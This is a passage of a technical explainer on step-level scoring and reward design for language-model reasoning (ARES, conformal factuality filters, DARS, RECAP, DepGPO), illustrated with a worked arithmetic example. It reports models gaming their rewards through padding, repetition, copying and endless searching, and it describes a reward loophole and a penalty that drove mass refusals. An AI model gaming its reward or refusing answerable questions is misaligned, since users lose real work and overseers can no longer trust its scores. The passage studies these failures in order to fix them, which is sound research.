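5. Carry out the whole procedure N times, and average the recorded probabilities for each step.

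In symbols, let C₁ to Cₙ be the facts in the question and Cₙ₊ₖ the k-th step. Let α be a list of ones and zeros that marks which earlier claims are kept, and let E be the entailment model. The score of step k is

τₖ = Σ Pr[α] · E(C(α), Cₙ₊ₖ)

where the sum runs over every possible α, and C(α) is the set of kept claims. For the facts in the question, with pᵢ the probability of keeping fact i,

Pr[α] = ∏ pᵢ^(αᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − αᵢ)

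The paper also prints αᵢ as the second exponent, but then the probabilities would not add up to 1. Each later step multiplies Pr[α] by the step's entailment probability if the step is kept, and by 1 minus that probability if it is discarded. The number of possible lists doubles with every claim, so the procedure samples them.

Suppose the program keeps all the facts about the pens, and the entailment model gives S1 a probability of 0.1. It gives every other step 0.9 if all its premises remain and 0 if any is missing. S2 then scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, S3 scores 0.08, S4 scores 0.9 and S5 scores 0.07. These scores estimate soundness, so a grader shouldn't multiply them.

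### What the guarantee covers

You and colleagues prove how many runs are enough. For a solution of m steps, if

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every score is within ε of the exact τₖ. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of N independent values between 0 and 1 misses its true mean by ε or more with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). Adding this up over the m steps gives the formula. With δ and ε both 0.1, the five steps about the pens need 231 runs, and 100 steps need only 381. Many runs put the same question to the entailment model, so a program can reuse the answers. In practice, ARES needed between 3 and 31 percent of the samples in the formula.

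The guarantee covers only sampling error. If the entailment model gives the false claim 12 × 8 = 86 a probability of 0.95, more runs will bring the score for S1 closer to 0.95. One of the two models tested, Qwen3-4B, often accepted whatever claim came next, and ARES can't correct that.

The wording of a step can also affect whether it is accepted. Once the program has discarded S1, an entailment model should reject "That leaves 66 pens", but it may accept "86 − 20 = 66" as correct arithmetic that needs no premises. S3 and S5 could pass in the same way, and the wrong answer would look sound. The prompt would have to make clear that each equation is a claim about the shop.

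*ARBOR* (2026) relies less on a model's judgment. It tracks the state of the solution step by step, and a program uses that state to check whether the next step is sound. On three reasoning tasks, this flagged failures more accurately than local signals did. It works only on tasks with checkable answers and a finite number of possible solutions, which excludes mathematical proofs and open-ended reasoning.

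### Where ARES does better

You et al. compared ARES with simpler uses of the same language models. One gives the entailment model every earlier claim as a premise, whether or not it is correct. Another gives it only the question. A third has the model judge all the steps at once. The table shows macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps) as a percentage.

| Benchmark | Model | ARES | All earlier claims | Question only | Whole solution at once |
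|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | GPT-4o-mini | 64.0 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 64.3 |
| DeltaBench | GPT-4o-mini | 70.8 | 69.9 | 59.4 | 38.1 |
| ClaimTrees | GPT-4o-mini | 90.3 | 49.1 | 61.9 | 62.8 |
| Recipes | GPT-4o-mini | 63.3 | 42.8 | 58.9 | 53.0 |
| PRMBench | Qwen3-4B | 63.6 | 64.1 | 53.0 | 67.5 |
| DeltaBench | Qwen3-4B | 49.8 | 50.6 | 57.9 | 49.4 |
| ClaimTrees | Qwen3-4B | 72.3 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 50.2 |
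| Recipes | Qwen3-4B | 51.7 | 38.4 | 36.7 | 36.6 |

The headline result, 72.1 percent, is the average of ARES's four GPT-4o-mini scores. It is about 8 points higher than the average of the best competing score on each benchmark, and roughly 85 percent of that lead comes from ClaimTrees. On PRMBench, the judge that read the whole solution did slightly better than ARES with GPT-4o-mini and clearly better with Qwen3-4B. An older method that compares pairs of sentences also beat ARES on the recipes with Qwen3-4B, scoring 60.1.

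ClaimTrees consists of artificial chains of rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG". You et al. removed one rule from each chain, so every step from that point on was unsound. In one example, step 7 used a rule that didn't exist, and step 8 applied a real rule to the result. ARES gave both steps 0. When all earlier claims were treated as premises, step 7 got 0 but step 8 got 1.

That second pair of scores is correct for validity, since step 8 does follow from step 7. The benchmark's labels measure soundness, so they count step 8 as an error. The large gap on ClaimTrees therefore comes partly from the two methods measuring different properties. That difference doesn't explain the low score of the judge that read the whole solution, which fell to 38.5 percent on chains of 50 steps, where ARES still reached 86.7 percent.

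You and colleagues found that mistakes spread less in ordinary solutions, and that annotators don't always label the later steps as wrong. In these solutions, giving the model all the earlier claims works almost as well as ARES. When they inserted errors that no later step used, the judge that read the whole solution matched ARES and once beat it with a perfect score.

With a process reward model as its entailment model, ARES scored 73.3 percent on ClaimTrees chains of 10 steps, compared with 59.4 for the reward model on its own. But checking one step at a time with all the earlier claims as premises scored 71.5, so most of the improvement didn't come from sampling.

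The results for choosing between solutions are also mixed. Each test paired a correct solution from PRMBench with an altered version. When solutions were compared by their average step score, ARES picked the correct one 73 percent of the time, and the method that uses all earlier claims as premises did so 79 percent of the time, a difference within the margin of error. When only the last step's score counted, ARES got 66 percent and no other method got more than 31 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the low figures probably come from counting ties as failures. ARES has an advantage here because its last-step score already reflects doubt about the earlier steps.

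### Keeping a claim only with its ancestors

A reader who wants a shorter but reliable answer needs to know which claims to keep, instead of a score for each. An earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto individually deletes claims that look doubtful, so it can remove a step but leave a later one that refers to it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal, coherent factuality, which requires each remaining claim to be deducible from the question, the claims before it and accepted background facts.

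The method first gives each claim a risk score. GPT-4 writes five other answers to the same question, and the fewer of those answers contain a claim, the higher its score. A program removes every claim whose score is above a given threshold. It then goes through the dependency graph from the start and removes every claim that depends, directly or indirectly, on a removed one.

Suppose the risks for the pens are 0.8 for S1, 0.6 for S2, 0.4 for S3, 0 for S4 and 0.6 for S5.

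| Threshold | Claims with low enough risk | Claims left after the ancestor check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S4 | S4 |
| 0.4 | S3, S4 | S4 |
| 0.6 | S2, S3, S4, S5 | S4 |
| 0.8 | All five | All five |

Without the ancestor check, a threshold of 0.6 would let three inherited mistakes through. With it, the first threshold that lets a mistake through is 0.8.

Conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses checked examples to limit how often a method fails, sets the threshold. Suppose people have checked 99 solutions, and the chosen error rate is 10 percent. Each solution's value is the lowest threshold at which a mistake gets through, or infinity if the solution has no mistakes. The filter uses the highest threshold below the tenth lowest of these 99 values. If a new solution comes from the same source, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. A mistake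 can get through only if that value is among the lowest ten, which happens at most 10 percent of the time.

In general, with n checked solutions and an error rate of α, the limit is the value in place α(n + 1), rounded down, and

P(everything kept is coherently factual) ≥ 1 − α

This holds even if the risk scores are poor, because a poor score only makes the filter delete more. If the graphs are good and every solution contains an error, the filter's success rate is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With α = 0.1 and 99 checked solutions, the filter would then succeed between 90 and 91 percent of the time.

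The guarantee is an average over problems. If three quarters of the problems are easy, a filter could succeed on 99 percent of the easy ones and 63 percent of the hard ones and still reach 90 percent overall. The guarantee also depends on people labelling the checked solutions correctly, and it doesn't apply to a different kind of problem. A filter can meet it without giving a useful answer. In the pens example, the filter does so by keeping only the delivery cost, and an empty answer would also count as a success.

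On competition mathematics, the filter kept close to 80 percent of the claims at 90 percent factuality and nearly 90 percent at 85 percent. At the 90 percent setting, 64 percent of the error-free outputs still contained the right final answer. Using a simple chain, in which each claim depends on the one before it, generally kept fewer claims. The graphs made no sense for biographies, where most facts don't depend on one another.

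Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave the filtered answers back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. With a target error rate of 5 percent, this cut the share of wrong outputs from 28 to 10 percent. Doing the same with answers filtered one claim at a time cut it only to 26 percent. At higher target error rates, the difference between the two methods was about 5 to 6 percentage points.

### Extensions in 2026

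Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) report in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* that the original filter removes up to 60 percent of true claims when the target error rate is below 10 percent. One cause is the risk score. In one solution, the filter deleted all 12 correct claims because the model had used a valid but uncommon technique that rarely appeared in its other answers.

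Hittesdorf and colleagues learn a better score by replacing each yes-or-no decision in the filter with a smooth approximation, so that training can adjust the score to keep more true claims. They then use the learned score in the original filter, which preserves its guarantee. With this score, the filter kept nine of the 12 claims. On competition problems with a target error rate of 3 percent, it kept an average of 1.76 claims per problem, 141 percent more than the 0.73 it kept with the original score. But solutions had 7.3 claims on average, so the filter still deleted about three quarters of the claims, and it narrowly missed its target. It met its targets at error rates from 5 to 8 percent, where it kept 60 to 105 percent more claims than with the original score.

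The learned score also uses information that has little to do with whether a claim is right. In the example with 12 claims, a claim's confidence score rose by about 0.1 for each place further along in the solution, which accounted for 0.78 of the eighth claim's total of 2.66. Padding the solution with remarks would therefore raise the scores of the claims after them.

Other extensions act while the model is still writing. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, stop the model once an uncertainty score for the whole graph crosses a calibrated limit. They add a fixed penalty for each claim so that the score always rises and can't fall back below the limit after crossing it. Splitting a step in two therefore adds to the score. The order of the steps also matters. If S1 pushes the score over the limit, the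 model stops before writing S4, but S4 would be kept if it came first.

Wang and colleagues also offer the opposite guarantee, that the output contains all the true claims with a chosen probability, though it also admits some false ones. They had found that the original filter often returned nothing on a question-answering dataset, where it kept an average of 17 percent of the claims. A person who will check the answer may prefer a few false claims to missing true ones.

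*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) checks each claim as the model writes it and, when one fails, has the model try again from the verified claims. In the pens example, the model would have to rewrite S1 before S2 could use it. Each claim must be both true and deducible. Anything deducible from true claims is true, so the truth check is redundant in theory, but it can catch S2 even if the graph lacks its link to S1. With a 90 percent target, 91.7 percent of the output was scientifically valid. Answer accuracy improved only slightly, to 50.1 percent on a physics benchmark compared with 49.8 percent for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

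### Finding the fault or finding what to trust

The next table applies the six requirements for giving credit. It assumes one follow-through mark per step, sums the ARES scores, and counts the claims that the original conformal filter keeps.

| Requirement | Follow-through marks | ARES | Coherent factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge a mistake once | Yes | No | No |
| Leave independent steps alone | Yes | Yes, with a good entailment model | Depends on the risk score |
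| Never reward an added mistake | Yes | No | Depends on the risk score |
| Restore credit after a repair | Yes, if the student crosses out the mistake | Yes | Yes, if the graph is right |
| Ignore splitting and padding | Only with a fixed mark scheme | No | No |
| Weigh a mistake by what rests on it | No | Yes | Yes |

ARES can reward an added mistake because it tests whether a step follows from anything still available, even if the text gives a different reason for it. Suppose the model writes "That leaves 76 pens" after the mistake in S1. In the 90 percent of runs that discard S1, the entailment model can derive 76 from the question, so the step scores about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. "That leaves 66 pens", which follows from S1, scores 0.09. These scores are reasonable for a reader who wants to know how many pens are left, but they hide the second mistake from anyone checking the argument.

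The entries for coherent factuality depend on an optional risk score that averages a claim's own risk with the median risk of its descendants. With the invented risks, the doubtful S5 raises the risk of S4 from 0 to 0.3, although the delivery cost is unrelated to the slip. A second slip that restores the true value would also make S1 look safer, lowering its risk from 0.7 to 0.4 if the later claims then had a risk of 0. Scoring each claim separately avoids both problems, but the combined score kept more claims at strict targets.

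Only the follow-through marks distinguish the solution with one slip from the one with four. In both solutions, ARES gives S1, S2, S3 and S5 low scores, and the conformal filter keeps only S4. But a reader can't tell from a total of four follow-through marks out of five that 117 dollars is wrong.

A developer who needs both kinds of information could run the entailment model twice, once with all the earlier claims as premises and once with the sampling in ARES. You and colleagues treat these as competing methods, but together they distinguish four cases:

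| Score with all earlier claims | ARES score | Likely meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Sound step | S4 |
| Low | Low | Native mistake | S1 |
| High | Low | Inherited mistake | S2 |
| Low | High | True value that doesn't follow from the earlier mistake | "That leaves 76 pens" |

In the ClaimTrees example, the two scores correctly mark step 7 as a native mistake and step 8 as an inherited one. On harder material, the entailment model would have to accept a false claim as a premise in one run and ignore it in the other. The last row covers both a second slip that happens to cancel the first and a silent return to the right number, and neither score distinguishes the two.

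## Rewards that follow the dependency graph

ARES and follow-through marks grade a finished solution. To improve a model, training has to use such grades to make the model more or less likely to write each sentence again. Several recent methods use the dependencies between steps to decide the direction and size of each change.

### How credit reaches a sentence

Most of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train models by trial and reward. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each solution gets a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A solution's advantage is

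A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model answers the question about the pens eight times and gets it right six times. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Every word in a solution gets the same advantage, so S4 gets −1.73, just like S1.

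Step credit can change this in two ways. Some methods give each step its own reward and base the step's advantage on the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. Others keep the solution's advantage and multiply it by a weight for each step.

Multiplying has no effect when all the solutions in a group succeed or all fail, because every advantage is then zero. This is common on hard tasks. In *Credit Where It Matters*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave a model four attempts at each of 1,376 computer tasks, and in 61 percent of the groups all four attempts had the same outcome. Separate step rewards can still teach the model something in such groups.

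A drawback of summing rewards to the end of the solution is that the sums depend on the order of writing, even when the rewards follow the dependency graph. If the model works out the delivery cost first, the sum for S4 includes any reward later lost at S1.

### Padding, and the case for the minimum

The simplest step reward is a process reward model's score. Suppose valid steps score 0.9 and invalid ones 0.1. The step scores then total 3.7 for the pens solution and 4.5 for a correct five-step solution. Adding one true but useless remark to the wrong solution raises its total to 4.6, which is higher than the correct solution's.

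Models learn to exploit this. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the conditional reward model in *Linking Process to Outcome*, also trained a model on the scores of two other step scorers. The rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the outputs became long and repetitive. On one sequence problem, the model started properly and then wrote "Let's solve the first 9 terms" over and over.

*Stop Summation* (2025) proposed taking the minimum instead, which is called min-form credit. The value of a position is the lowest step score from there to the end. With the scores above, the wrong solution starts with a value of 0.1, however many good remarks it contains, and the correct one starts with 0.9. This removes the direct reward for padding, but the minimum still depends on the order of the steps and reflects only the worst mistake.

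Models can still game min-form credit when only the scorer checks their answers. Zhang and colleagues report that *Stop Summation* itself found this. In their own comparison on six mathematics benchmarks, a model averaged 42.2 percent when trained with min-form credit and no known answers, 46.7 percent when the reward also depended on the final answer matching the known one, and 43.7 percent when trained on known answers alone.

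### Rewards from the chain rule

The conditional reward model avoids paying for padding by making every reward zero or negative. For each step t, it estimates h(t), the probability that the solution goes wrong at that step if it had not gone wrong before. The reward is

r(t) = log(1 − h(t))

By the chain rule, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability that the solution never goes wrong. If h is 0.9 for S1 and 0.1 for the other steps, S1 gets −2.30 and the others −0.11 each, for a total of −2.72. The solution with four slips gets −9.32. A useless remark with an h of 0.1 lowers the total by 0.11, so padding never raises it, but splitting a step in two also lowers it slightly.

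Zhang and colleagues train the model on solutions with a known outcome and a label for the first wrong step. If the answer is right, training raises the estimated probability that the solution has no mistakes. If the answer is wrong, training lowers that probability and raises the probability that the first mistake is at the labelled step. When choosing the best of 128 solutions, a scorer trained without the location labels picked a right one for 38.2 percent of competition problems. This rose to 47.6 percent with a tenth of the labels and 56.6 percent with all of them.

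The method inherits the weaknesses of its labels. Zhang and colleagues define a solution as going wrong when it can no longer reach the right answer, which concerns contribution rather than validity. Their training set used continuations to label the steps. If a step passes when at least one of eight continuations succeeds, and the model recovers from S1 30 percent of the time, S1 has a 94 percent chance of passing, and the label for the first mistake would probably fall on a later step. A solution in which two slips cancel out also counts as correct throughout. The labels don't show whether steps after the first mistake contain new ones, so the −9.32 for four slips assumes an ability that the labels don't directly train.

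The total also cannot recover after the model corrects an error. If the scorer gives S1 an h of 0.9 and the model then corrects the product, S1's reward of −2.30 remains in the total, and later rewards can only lower it further.

The training results were good, though some of the tests were small. Trained without known answers, the model averaged 48.5 percent on the six benchmarks, more than with min-form credit or training on known answers. Adding a check of the final answer raised the average to 49.7 percent. The largest lead over min-form credit was on a 30-problem competition, where the scores were 43.3 and 26.6 percent, a difference of five problems. A model trained on the logarithm of an ordinary scorer's output averaged only about 35 percent on the six benchmarks, and its responses got shorter during training, so the conditional scores mattered as well as the formula.

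### Rewarding changes in a total

Another way to avoid rewarding padding is to reward only progress. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DARS, which starts from a list of conditions that a successful attempt must meet, with arrows from each premise to the conditions that depend on it. When an agent shops for a lotion, for example, the product type is a premise of the size and the scent, but the price limit is independent.

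A language model reads the finished attempt and marks the steps at which each condition becomes verified, broken or repaired. A repair only cancels the break, and the condition has to be verified again before it counts. Each verified condition has the weight

w = e^(−λd)

where d is the number of arrows from its nearest broken ancestor and λ sets the strength of the discount. With no broken ancestor, the weight is 1. Broken and unverified conditions count as zero. The total is the sum of the weights divided by the number of conditions, and a step's reward is the change it makes to the total. If the agent picks a body wash by mistake, the size and scent lose credit and the price keeps it.

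The table shows this applied to the pens with λ = 1. Each sentence counts as a condition that the model has verified locally, unless the sentence contains a slip.

| Step | State | Distance from S1 | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Broken | | 0 | 0 |
| S2 | Verified | 1 | 0.368 | 0.074 |
| S3 | Verified | 2 | 0.135 | 0.027 |
| S4 | Verified | Not connected | 1 | 0.200 |
| S5 | Verified | 3 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
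| Total | | | 1.553 | 0.311 |

Each step of a correct solution would earn 0.2, for a total of 1. S1 gets zero instead of a negative reward because the model had not yet verified anything that the slip could spoil. Training still discourages the slip because the rewards from S1 to the end add up to only 0.311, compared with 1 for a correct solution.

The discount λ determines where the total falls between two of the earlier meanings of a score. At λ = 0, inherited mistakes carry no penalty, and the total is the share of valid steps. With full masking (infinite λ), a condition with a broken ancestor adds nothing to the total, which is then the share of sound steps. Chen and colleagues compared four settings on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out in text, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

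| Discount | Pens, one slip | Pens, four slips | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 90.2% |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 94.3% |
| λ = 1 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 91.4% |
| Full masking | 0.20 | 0.20 | 84.2% |

Moderate discounting did best, which suggests that work built on a mistake deserves partial credit. Each figure is a run's best validation result on 128 games, so the two moderate settings differ by about four games. In a longer comparison, removing the discount lowered success from 92.0 to 86.0 percent.

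### When a second mistake raises the total

Suppose the solution also contains a mistake in S3. S3 loses its weight of 0.135, but S5 is now one arrow from its nearest broken ancestor instead of three, so its weight rises from 0.050 to 0.368. The total rises from 0.311 to 0.347, so the model gets a higher reward for two mistakes than for one.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a second break can raise the weight of a single condition, and that repairing the nearer break can lower the total. They compared their rule with one that uses the strongest discount from any broken ancestor. Under that rule, the pens would get 0.284 after the second slip, so the mistake isn't rewarded. The two rules gave the same totals on all the shopping graphs and 99.8 percent of the ALFWorld graphs, so the fault can hardly have affected those results. But those graphs are short, and the fault is more likely to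 matter in long chains of reasoning.

Distance also makes the total sensitive to redundant links. If the annotator adds an arrow from S1 to S5, which already depends on S1 through S2 and S3, the soundness labels don't change. But S5 moves closer to the mistake, so the total rises to 0.374.

One possible remedy, offered here as a suggestion that nobody has tested in training, is to count broken ancestors instead of measuring distance:

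w = e^(−λb)

where b is the number of broken ancestors. With λ = 1, the pens solution gets 0.421 with the slip in S1 and 0.301 with a second slip in S3. A new break removes the condition's own credit and can only increase b elsewhere, so it can never raise the total. Redundant links have no effect because they add no ancestors. The suggestion still discounts inherited mistakes, and splitting one faulty step into two faulty conditions would count the fault twice.

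### Repairs and chains in mathematics

DARS restores credit after a repair, so an annotator who overlooks later numbers that depend on the error can give too much credit. Suppose the model reaches 117 dollars and then writes "12 × 8 is 96, not 86". If the annotator marks only S1 as repaired and verified, the total rises to 1 although 66, 132 and 117 are still wrong. Correcting a number in a calculation changes every result that uses it, whereas choosing the right product in a shop may leave an earlier choice of size valid. Chen and colleagues require the annotator to mark a later condition as broken if its own evidence is wrong.

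Repairs are also the hardest events to label consistently. When the same annotator labelled 1,000 failed ALFWorld attempts twice, chance-corrected agreement was 0.84 for verified conditions, 0.68 for broken ones and 0.59 for repairs. In a separate audit of 54 cases, most of them chosen for their difficulty, reviewers found major errors in eight.

For mathematics, the method differs from the worked example in two ways. First, the conditions are results that the problem requires, such as "76 pens left", so S2 would not count as verified. This makes it hard to inflate the total by splitting sentences. Second, the graph is a plain chain of required results. If the delivery cost comes fourth in the chain, it is three arrows from the broken first result and earns 0.01 instead of 0.2. S4 is then penalized for an unrelated mistake, which a dependency graph should prevent.

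Chen and colleagues tested this simplification on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Training with the graph of requirements gave 63.2 percent success, and replacing the graph with a chain in the order of the agent's actions lowered that to 49.0 percent. A comparable run of the baseline method without DARS reached 65.9 percent. A limit on the size of each reward seems to have reduced DARS's success, since removing the limit raised it to 67.7 percent.

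They also tried a reward that stops at the first mistake and uses no graph. Compared with the baseline, it raised success by 3.2 points on ALFWorld, where the graphs are chains. On WebShop, it lowered the average score for meeting a task's requirements by 42 points, and success fell to zero on a task that requires searching for answers.

### How much DARS helps

The baseline, GiGPO, extends GRPO by comparing actions that different attempts took from the same situation. On ALFWorld, DARS raised the final success rate of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 86.9 to 96.9 percent. GiGPO had reached 90.2 percent before declining, so DARS leads its best measured checkpoint by 6.7 points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 98.6 and 98.1 percent, leaving little room for improvement. Chen and colleagues repeated the evaluations but ran the training only once for each result, so they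 didn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

Sometimes the advantage is only faster learning. In a WebShop comparison from the same starting model, DARS led GiGPO by five points after 150 training steps, but GiGPO caught up by step 200. When both methods continued from an already trained model, DARS's gain beyond the effect of extra training was zero at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.5 points at 7 billion.

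In mathematics without tools, DARS raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 57.5 to 58.2 percent, and that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 79.2 to 79.5 percent. Giving the smaller model one reward for the whole response, based on the same annotations, produced only 56.9 percent, so rewarding individual steps helped. But fewer than 4 percent of the credited passages had a negative reward, so these experiments mostly tested which good steps to reinforce and provide little evidence about penalizing bad ones.

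### Searching without answering

Partial credit can also teach a model not to answer. On questions that require searching for evidence, the DARS total rises when the agent finds a needed fact, and the agent can keep most of that credit without ever answering. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with graph credit alone, it eventually kept searching instead of answering. Even its best checkpoint was less accurate on held-out questions than GiGPO, at 36.9 percent versus 39.5 percent.

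They added a bonus for reaching a supported answer and penalties for giving an unsupported answer or no answer. Those terms alone made the model stop searching, and accuracy fell to 24.6 percent. Combined with graph credit, the same terms raised accuracy to 41.6 percent.

When a model is rewarded for changes in a total score, it normally can't earn credit by undoing and redoing its work, because the loss from undoing cancels the gain from redoing. An earlier experiment removed the losses and rewarded only progress. The number of rewarded events per attempt doubled, from 8.6 to 17.3, while the success rate fell from 17 to 14 percent.

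Limiting the size of each reward reopens this loophole slightly. With a limit of 0.3, breaking the first of three connected conditions reduces the total reward by 0.3 instead of 0.83. Repairing the condition and verifying it again then add 0.3 each, for a net gain of 0.3. Chen and colleagues found breaks followed by repairs in at most 1.5 percent of 57,600 training attempts, with no upward trend. The models hadn't learned to exploit the loophole in those runs, though they might with longer training.

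### Passing responsibility back from the answer

RECAP, the method in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, multiplies a solution's advantage by step weights. It first passes responsibility backward through the dependency graph. The final answer starts with a responsibility of 1, and each step divides its responsibility among its premises. If all links count equally, S5 has 1 and passes 0.5 each to S3 and S4. S3 passes its 0.5 to S2, which passes it to S1. In practice, links to necessary premises count more than links to helpful context, and links to repeated statements count for nothing.

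Extra links can move responsibility but can't create it, because each step has a fixed amount to pass on. If the annotator adds a link from S1 to S5, S5 divides its responsibility among three premises, which leaves S1 with 0.67 and S4 with only 0.33.

Responsibility doesn't show where the fault is, since S1 and S4 both have 0.5 in the correct graph. RECAP needs a second signal for that, the change Δ in how likely the model considers the right answer after each step. It combines the two as

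score = responsibility × e^(α · s · Δ)

where s is +1 for a solution with a positive advantage and −1 for one with a negative advantage, and α sets the influence of the second signal. In a failed solution, a step that makes the right answer less likely therefore gets a higher score and a larger penalty. RECAP limits extreme values of Δ, divides each score by the solution's average and mixes the result with a uniform weight.

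The next table uses the invented chances of reaching 137 dollars from earlier in place of the model's estimates. It assumes α = 1, limits Δ to between −1 and 1, treats all steps as equally long and gives the uniform weight 70 percent of the mixture, as in one of the paper's experiments.

| Step | Responsibility | Change Δ | Score | Share of the usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.5 | −1.00 | 1.36 | 102% |
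| S2 | 0.5 | −0.41 | 0.75 | 88% |
| S3 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.00 | 94% |
| S4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 82% |
| S5 | 1 | −1.00 | 2.72 | 134% |

S4 still gets a penalty, though the smallest one. S5 gets the largest, even though its subtraction is right, because it has the most responsibility and makes the wrong answer explicit. The exact values depend on the invented figures, but the likelihood of the right answer can drop at a valid step that carries an earlier mistake forward, because it measures contribution.

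RECAP aims mainly to shorten reasoning without losing accuracy. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points more accurate than GRPO on four benchmarks, and its solutions were 8 to 31 percent shorter. On a distilled DeepSeek model that already reasons at length, it was 2.0 to 5.4 points more accurate than GRPO, but its solutions were slightly longer.

The graph accounts for most of the gain. Averaged over the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy was 81.9 percent with both signals, 78.3 percent without responsibility and 81.3 percent without the likelihood signal. Shuffling the responsibility scores among the steps of a solution gave 79.1 percent, so uneven weights alone don't explain the improvement. The likelihood signal, which is meant to locate faults, added only 0.6 points, so the results are better evidence for favoring useful steps than for penalizing the faulty ones.

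The trained model also wrote fewer steps that had no path to the answer. Their share was 5.4 to 5.7 percent across three annotators, compared with 19.5 to 25.3 percent after GRPO. Two of the annotators weren't used in training, so the model hadn't just adapted to the one that drew its graphs. However, RECAP doesn't penalize useless remarks in correct solutions. With the mixture in the table, such a remark still gets 70 percent of the usual positive advantage.

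### Changing the size but not the sign

DepGPO, a method by Li and colleagues, trains agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Software can record which files each command reads and writes, so the method can find the links without asking a language model. It traces them backward from the files and other resources that the task's final test inspects.

A command that writes to a file gets credit equal to the share of its lines that reach those resources, either directly or through later commands. A command that only reads gets credit for the writes it supports:

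credit = sum of 0.5^d × (credit of each supported write)

where d is the number of links to the write. A file inspection that leads directly to a fully useful edit gets 0.5, for example. DepGPO adds up the credits within each step and calculates the weight

f = (the step's credit − the lowest credit) / (the average of these differences)

After adjusting for the amount of text in each step, the method multiplies the solution's advantage by the step's weight, f. The weight is never negative, so a step in a failed attempt can get a smaller penalty or none, but never a reward. The least relevant step has a weight of zero, so its text gets no direct training signal. An error in the graph can therefore put the signal on the wrong step but can't reverse it.

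The pens solution shows a drawback of this caution. Suppose each sentence counts as a write and gets full credit if the answer uses it. All five sentences then get the same credit, so DepGPO falls back on equal weights and gives S4 the same penalty as S1. If the model added a remark that nothing uses, the remark would get no penalty and the other five steps would each get 1.2 times the usual penalty. The method distinguishes relevant steps from irrelevant ones, but not right steps from wrong ones.

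Relevance can still be useful when attempts contain many commands. In 18 reference solutions with at least five commands, a median of 18 percent of the commands had a path to what the test inspected. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks, DepGPO raised the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter model from 15.3 percent to 25.2 percent, while GRPO with the same training data lowered it to 11.1 percent. A 27-billion-parameter model reached 37.8 percent with DepGPO and 25.1 percent with GRPO.

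DepGPO beat the best competing training method by 3.2 to 10.0 points across two models, two sets of training data and two versions of the benchmark. The margins of error come from repeating the evaluation, not the training. Giving full credit to every write, whether or not the test depended on it, lowered the smaller model's success rate from 25.2 to 18.7 percent, and ignoring read-only commands lowered it to 21.4 percent. These comparisons support tracing dependencies, but the tracing is reliable because reads and writes are recorded, and ordinary prose has no equivalent record.

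### Copied and empty sentences

A sentence can earn credit without adding anything if the scorer checks only whether it has support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages and receive a reward equal to the share of their sentences that have support. A sentence copied from a passage is almost certain to have support. After GRPO training, one model's reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 percent, while the copied share of its text rose from 38.8 to 72.8 percent. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and contained the expected answer less often.

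Two common remedies for copying caused other problems. A penalty for drifting from the original model kept copying at its old level, but the share of empty sentences rose from 21.5 to 28.5 percent and refusals more than doubled. A penalty for copying raised the share of empty sentences to 67.4 percent, and the model refused 64.5 percent of the questions.

A model can pad a chain of reasoning in the same way. Adding "There are 12 boxes" and "Each pen costs 2 dollars" to the pens solution raises the share of sound steps from one in five to three in seven. DARS gives such sentences no reward because they establish no new condition, and RECAP does not pass responsibility through repeated statements.

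Pham and colleagues instead give credit to a sentence only if it isn't copied, says more than the question and is supported by the passages. They then compare each sentence with all the sentences the model sampled for that question, using the formula that GRPO applies to whole solutions. A sentence that fails any test gets the lowest advantage in the group. If the group were just the five sentences about the pens, and credit for validity were 0 for S1 and 1 for the others, S1 would get an advantage of −2 and the others +0.5. Unlike a weight on the solution's advantage, this comparison can reward S4 even though the answer is wrong.

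Across 20 combinations of models and question sets, the method cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38 percent and increased the number of supported sentences by a median of 46 percent. It doesn't use links between sentences, so a grader of reasoning would still need the graph to tell whether a valid sentence depends on a mistake.

### The four methods against the six requirements

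The next table applies the six requirements for giving credit to the four training methods.

| Requirement | Conditional rewards | DARS | RECAP | DepGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge a mistake once | Yes, with accurate scores | Only without a discount | No | No |
| Leave independent steps alone | In the rewards, not in their sums | In the rewards, if the graph is right, but not in their sums | No | No |
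| Never reward an added mistake | Yes, with accurate scores | No | No | No |
| Restore credit after a repair | No | Yes, if the annotator updates the later steps | Yes | Yes |
| Ignore splitting and padding | No, both cost credit | Yes, if the conditions come from the problem | Mostly | Padding only |
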